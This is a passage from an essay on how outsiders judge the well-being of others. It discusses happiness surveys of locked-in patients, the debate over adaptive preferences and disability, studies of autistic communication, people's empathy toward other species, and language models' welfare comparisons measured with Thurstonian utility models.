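The unhappiest patients may not have replied. Patients who skipped the well-being questions were in more pain than those who answered them. Everyone invited belonged to an association, so they were probably in stable health and had some social contact. The helpers may also have influenced the answers. Bruno and colleagues think that most of these biases would make the patients look happier than they were.

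If all 103 members who are not in the final sample were unhappy, then 47 of 168, or 28 per cent, were happy; if all 103 were happy, the figure is 89 per cent. So we can't conclude from the survey that most locked-in patients are happy. But a substantial number say they are, which is enough to refute the view that such a life must be miserable.

Patients who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer tended to be happier. They may have adjusted by giving up old ambitions and finding new ones. But unhappy patients may die sooner, which would leave a higher share of happy patients among the survivors even if nobody adjusted.

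Following the same people over time helps with this problem. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a study of 39 locked-in patients who answered surveys in 2007 and 2013. Nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, and how disabled they were in 2007 did not predict how they rated their lives six years later. The study still leaves out anyone who died or stopped answering between the two surveys.

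People often don't fully adjust to disability. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, an Australian study, cites evidence that some people's well-being declines for a long time after they become disabled. Outsiders are therefore right that disability can make people less happy, though they often seem to overestimate how much.

### Adapted preferences

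A sceptic can accept the figures and still distrust what they measure. People who can't change their situation may come to like it, as an oppressed woman may come to prefer her narrow life. On an account that comes from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, a preference is *adaptive* if a person forms it because her options are limited and what she prefers is worse than what she could otherwise have had. The sceptic thinks that many disabled people are content because their preferences are adaptive.

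The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies to this objection in her book *The Minority Body*. She discusses only physical disability. In her summary, *Precis of The Minority Body*, she argues that physical disability does not by itself make a life better or worse. In her view, it can still cause some harm, and it can be bad for particular people because of what else is in their lives. She relies heavily on disabled people who say they value being disabled, so she has to explain why we should believe them.

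According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Barnes gives three answers. First, if limited options were enough to discredit a preference, we would have to distrust men who are content to be men, because they can't become pregnant. Second, the sceptic assumes that being disabled is worse than not being disabled, which is the point in dispute. Third, disbelieving people because they belong to a stigmatised group is what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls *testimonial injustice*.

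The reviewers agree that the sceptic begs the question, but add that the same objection can apply to Barnes. On the Sen–Nussbaum account, calling a preference non-adaptive requires assuming that the person's situation is not worse. If neither side may make its assumption, perhaps nobody can use the testimony to settle whether disability is bad.

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but..." Reasoning?*, finds the comparison with other groups less damaging to the sceptic than Barnes does. The sceptic can say that being a man is not a worse condition, so the charge of adaptation doesn't apply there. Barnes also argues that we have often been wrong about the lives of minorities, such as gay people, and should be slower to disbelieve disabled people. Marsh points out that a hermit who feels no need for other people could make the same argument. Many of us would still think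 the hermit is missing something, though this is hard to prove.

Marsh also distinguishes claims of different strength. A woman who has been deaf from birth is in an excellent position to know whether she is happy and values being deaf. She is in a weaker position to know that she would have been no happier if she could hear, because she has never heard anything. A hearing person who says that he would have been less happy deaf has the same problem, because he has never been deaf. She can learn even less from her own experience about whether deaf people in general are as well off as hearing people. Other disabled people judge their own disabilities differently, and Marsh quotes a woman with brittle bones who is happy with her life but hates her disability.

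The sceptic tends to confuse two kinds of adaptation. Suppose a man loses the use of his legs and after three years again calls his life "good". He may enjoy his days as much as before, because he now spends them on things he can do. Or he may enjoy them less, but have lowered his idea of a good day. In the first case his report is accurate, and an outsider who expected misery was wrong because she forgot that people adjust. Only the second case involves a loss that his report doesn't show. The scale in the locked-in survey reduces this danger by comparing patients' present with their own past, although their memory of the past may change as well.

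Marsh's best argument for trusting such reports is that the sceptic's reasoning applies to everyone. People in general adjust to disappointments and overlook small daily annoyances. They may also overlook improvements, since we live longer and are richer than people were a century ago but aren't clearly much happier. Someone who dismisses a disabled man's contentment as adaptation should distrust her own contentment for the same reason.

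Even accurate reports of contentment don't settle every question about how to treat people. *Disability, rationality, and justice* distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's well-being from preferences that are a poor guide to justice. A man who uses a wheelchair may stay at home because no building in his town has a ramp, and be happy doing so. The town may still owe him ramps even if he is right that his life is going well.

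*Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of studies, reports that these adults rated their own lives higher than other people rated them on their behalf. It suggests that the adults may have had too narrow a range of experience to compare their lives with other people's, and that caregivers judged by the standard of their own, broader lives. But caregivers, like Socrates judging the fool, may also know only their own kind of life. As with Mill's test, this raises the question of who should count as a competent judge.

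### Misreading in both directions

Most of a locked-in patient's brain works as it did before the stroke, so the outsider is judging a mind much like his own in a very different body. Autism is closer to a difference in how the brain is wired. Doctors diagnose it partly by difficulties in social communication, and for a long time most researchers attributed those difficulties entirely to the autistic person. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton proposed instead that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because they differ, which he called the *double empathy problem*.

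There is some evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, cite studies in which non-autistic people struggled to identify autistic people's facial expressions and mental states, and overestimated how egocentric autistic people were. In another study, non-autistic people said they had been helpful to autistic people when there was no sign that they had. These findings come mostly from single studies with small samples. Far more research has tested how well autistic people read non-autistic people, and tests in that direction can detect only autistic people's errors.

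Crompton and her colleagues had already tried to test both directions at once by having people pass a story along a chain. A researcher tells the story to the first person, who retells it to the second, and so on, and the researchers count how many details survive at each step. In the original experiment, described in *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, 72 adults took part in chains that were all autistic, all non-autistic or mixed. The autistic chains passed on the story as well as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost details faster. People also reported better rapport with partners of their own kind.

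This was just what Milton's idea would predict, but the evidence was weaker than the number of participants suggests. There were nine chains of eight people, and only three of the chains were mixed. The main analysis treated all 72 people as separate data points, even though nobody could pass on a detail that the previous person had left out. One forgetful person near the start of a mixed chain could lower the scores of everyone who followed.

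The 2025 study was much larger. Crompton and colleagues published their predictions and methods in advance, recruited at three universities in Britain and the United States, and used an analysis that accounted for how results within each chain were related.

| | Original experiment | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 | 311 |
| Chains of each type | 3 | 18 planned |
| People in a full chain | 8 | 6 |
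| Material | a fictional story | a fictional story and a factual passage |
| Did mixed chains lose more? | yes | no |
| Rapport | higher between people of the same kind | highest in non-autistic chains |

The mixed chains did no worse than the others. The results for the fictional story were about eight times as probable under a model that ignored the type of chain as under one that included it, and those for the factual passage were about 125 times as probable. Autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic chains, which nobody had predicted. Rapport was about equally low in mixed and autistic chains and higher in non-autistic ones, so matching people by diagnosis did not generally improve it.

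The finding that held up is that autistic people shared information with one another about as well as non-autistic people did. *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* reports the same result for a mainly visual and spatial task. This counts against the view that autistic people communicate badly whoever they are with. But the better test did not support Milton's most distinctive prediction, that communication breaks down between the two groups.

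Crompton and colleagues suggest that their more varied sample may have hidden the effect, because people also differed in age, gender and ethnicity. They also suggest that some autistic participants may have worked hard to appear non-autistic. Both explanations are possible, but the researchers thought of them after seeing the results. A more basic limitation is that retelling a story doesn't require understanding the person who told it. A listener can remember all thirty details without realising that the speaker was anxious. So the result doesn't show how well the two groups read each other's feelings, which is what matters for judging each other's lives.

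### Empathy for other species

We can't ask other species to rate their lives, but researchers can ask people how well they *think* they understand other species. In *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) showed people online pairs of photographs from a set of 52 species, including humans, four plants and a fungus. Some people chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they felt "better able to understand". Others chose which of the two they would save from death. After removing unreliable answers and limiting the sample to European adults, the researchers had 2,347 raters.

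A species' score was the proportion of its pairings in which raters chose it. Scores for empathy ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 and fell as species became more distantly related to humans. Distance is the time since a species' ancestors separated from ours, about 6.7 million years for chimpanzees and 1.5 billion for plants. The scores stopped falling at about 611 million years, though that point could lie anywhere from 518 to 703 million. Roughly, raters felt they understood a mammal better than a fish, but ancestry made little difference to their choices among organisms beyond that point.

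These scores do not measure how accurately people understand each species. Nobody checked whether the animal in each photograph was frightened or calm, so there were no correct answers to compare the raters' choices with. The oak got a score, although it presumably has no emotions to understand. Because raters had to choose one picture from each pair, even a species that nobody understood would sometimes win. To test accuracy, experimenters would need to see whether people could tell apart animals whose states were known from other evidence, such as injured fish with and without a painkiller.

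Miralles and colleagues think that raters responded to visible features they share with other species. Starfish and their relatives, which have no obvious head or front, scored about as low as plants and fungi, despite being much more closely related to us. But a feature can attract empathy without indicating that an animal can feel. Ancestry is not a reliable guide to feeling either, since a cuttlefish and a scallop are equally closely related to us, but only the cuttlefish has a large brain.

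The feeling of understanding still matters, because people act on it. Scores for empathy and for willingness to save a species were closely correlated (0.87, where 1 is a perfect match), except that people were unusually willing to save the oak and unusually unwilling to save the tick. According to Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, people often feel more compassion for octopuses or bees after learning what these animals can do. The new feeling responds to facts about the animal and not only to its face, though that doesn't prove the feeling is more accurate.

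### Language models as judges

A language model can also compare the welfare of humans, animals and machines, and its comparisons might seem like an outside opinion. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues developed a way to study such opinions. They give a model many choices between two outcomes and test whether its answers fit a single scale of value. One choice could be between sparing one person and sparing ten dogs a year of pain.

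*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which uses the same approach, names the statistical tool as a Thurstonian model. In its standard form, each outcome has an average value m and a spread s, because a judge doesn't always answer in the same way. The probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is:

P(A over B) = Φ( (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

Here Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the person's relief is worth 1 more than the dogs', and the square root is 1, the model should choose the person about 84 per cent of the time. This scale, like the bat's preferences in the vet's surgery, has no natural zero point.

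Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' answers fit such a scale better. This is evidence that the answers are not random, but consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, a judge who ranked all beings by weight would be perfectly consistent, but would save an elephant before a child. The models were also trained on human writing, so if one of them rates a dog's pain below a person's, that rating is not independent support for our opinion.

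A good fit also doesn't by itself show that the model is responding to the beings in the question. If its answers favour the dogs when the question uses the word "pain" and the person when it uses "suffering", the fitted values describe its reactions to words. Its answers can count as a view of dogs and people only if they stay the same under many rewordings. Even then, we would need evidence about the dogs to say whether that view was right.

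### Without ancestry or language in common

The best evidence in these studies comes from cases where the judge and the person being judged have the most in common. A locked-in patient once lived without the condition, remembers that life, and can spell out answers in a language the researcher speaks, yet outsiders still misjudge how good her life is. Errors may be larger for stranger minds, but these studies don't show how much larger, or in which direction. Outsiders seem to underestimate how good life with a disability is, but they might overestimate how well an animal is doing if it hides its pain.

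The lesson about adjustment may not apply to other kinds of minds either. People recover from many losses because their feelings tend to settle after a change, but an engineer could build a mind whose feelings never settled. If such a mind lost its freedom, its thousandth day in captivity would feel as bad as its first, and an observer who had learned from the locked-in survey to expect adjustment would underestimate its misery.

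Patients with total locked-in syndrome can't move even their eyes, so they can't answer a questionnaire. We can still make a reasonable guess about them from what other patients report, because their brains are so similar. We share ancestry but no language with a bat, language but no ancestry with a language model, and neither with the alien that has the ring.

We might learn an alien's language by spending time with it. Suppose it begs and makes a certain sound whenever something crushes its limb, and we translate the sound as "pain". We would base that translation on the crushed limb and the begging, which we could already see. If the alien later made the same sound in the dark, we would learn that it was in that state again, but not how the state feels or whether it is worse than a stubbed toe is for us.
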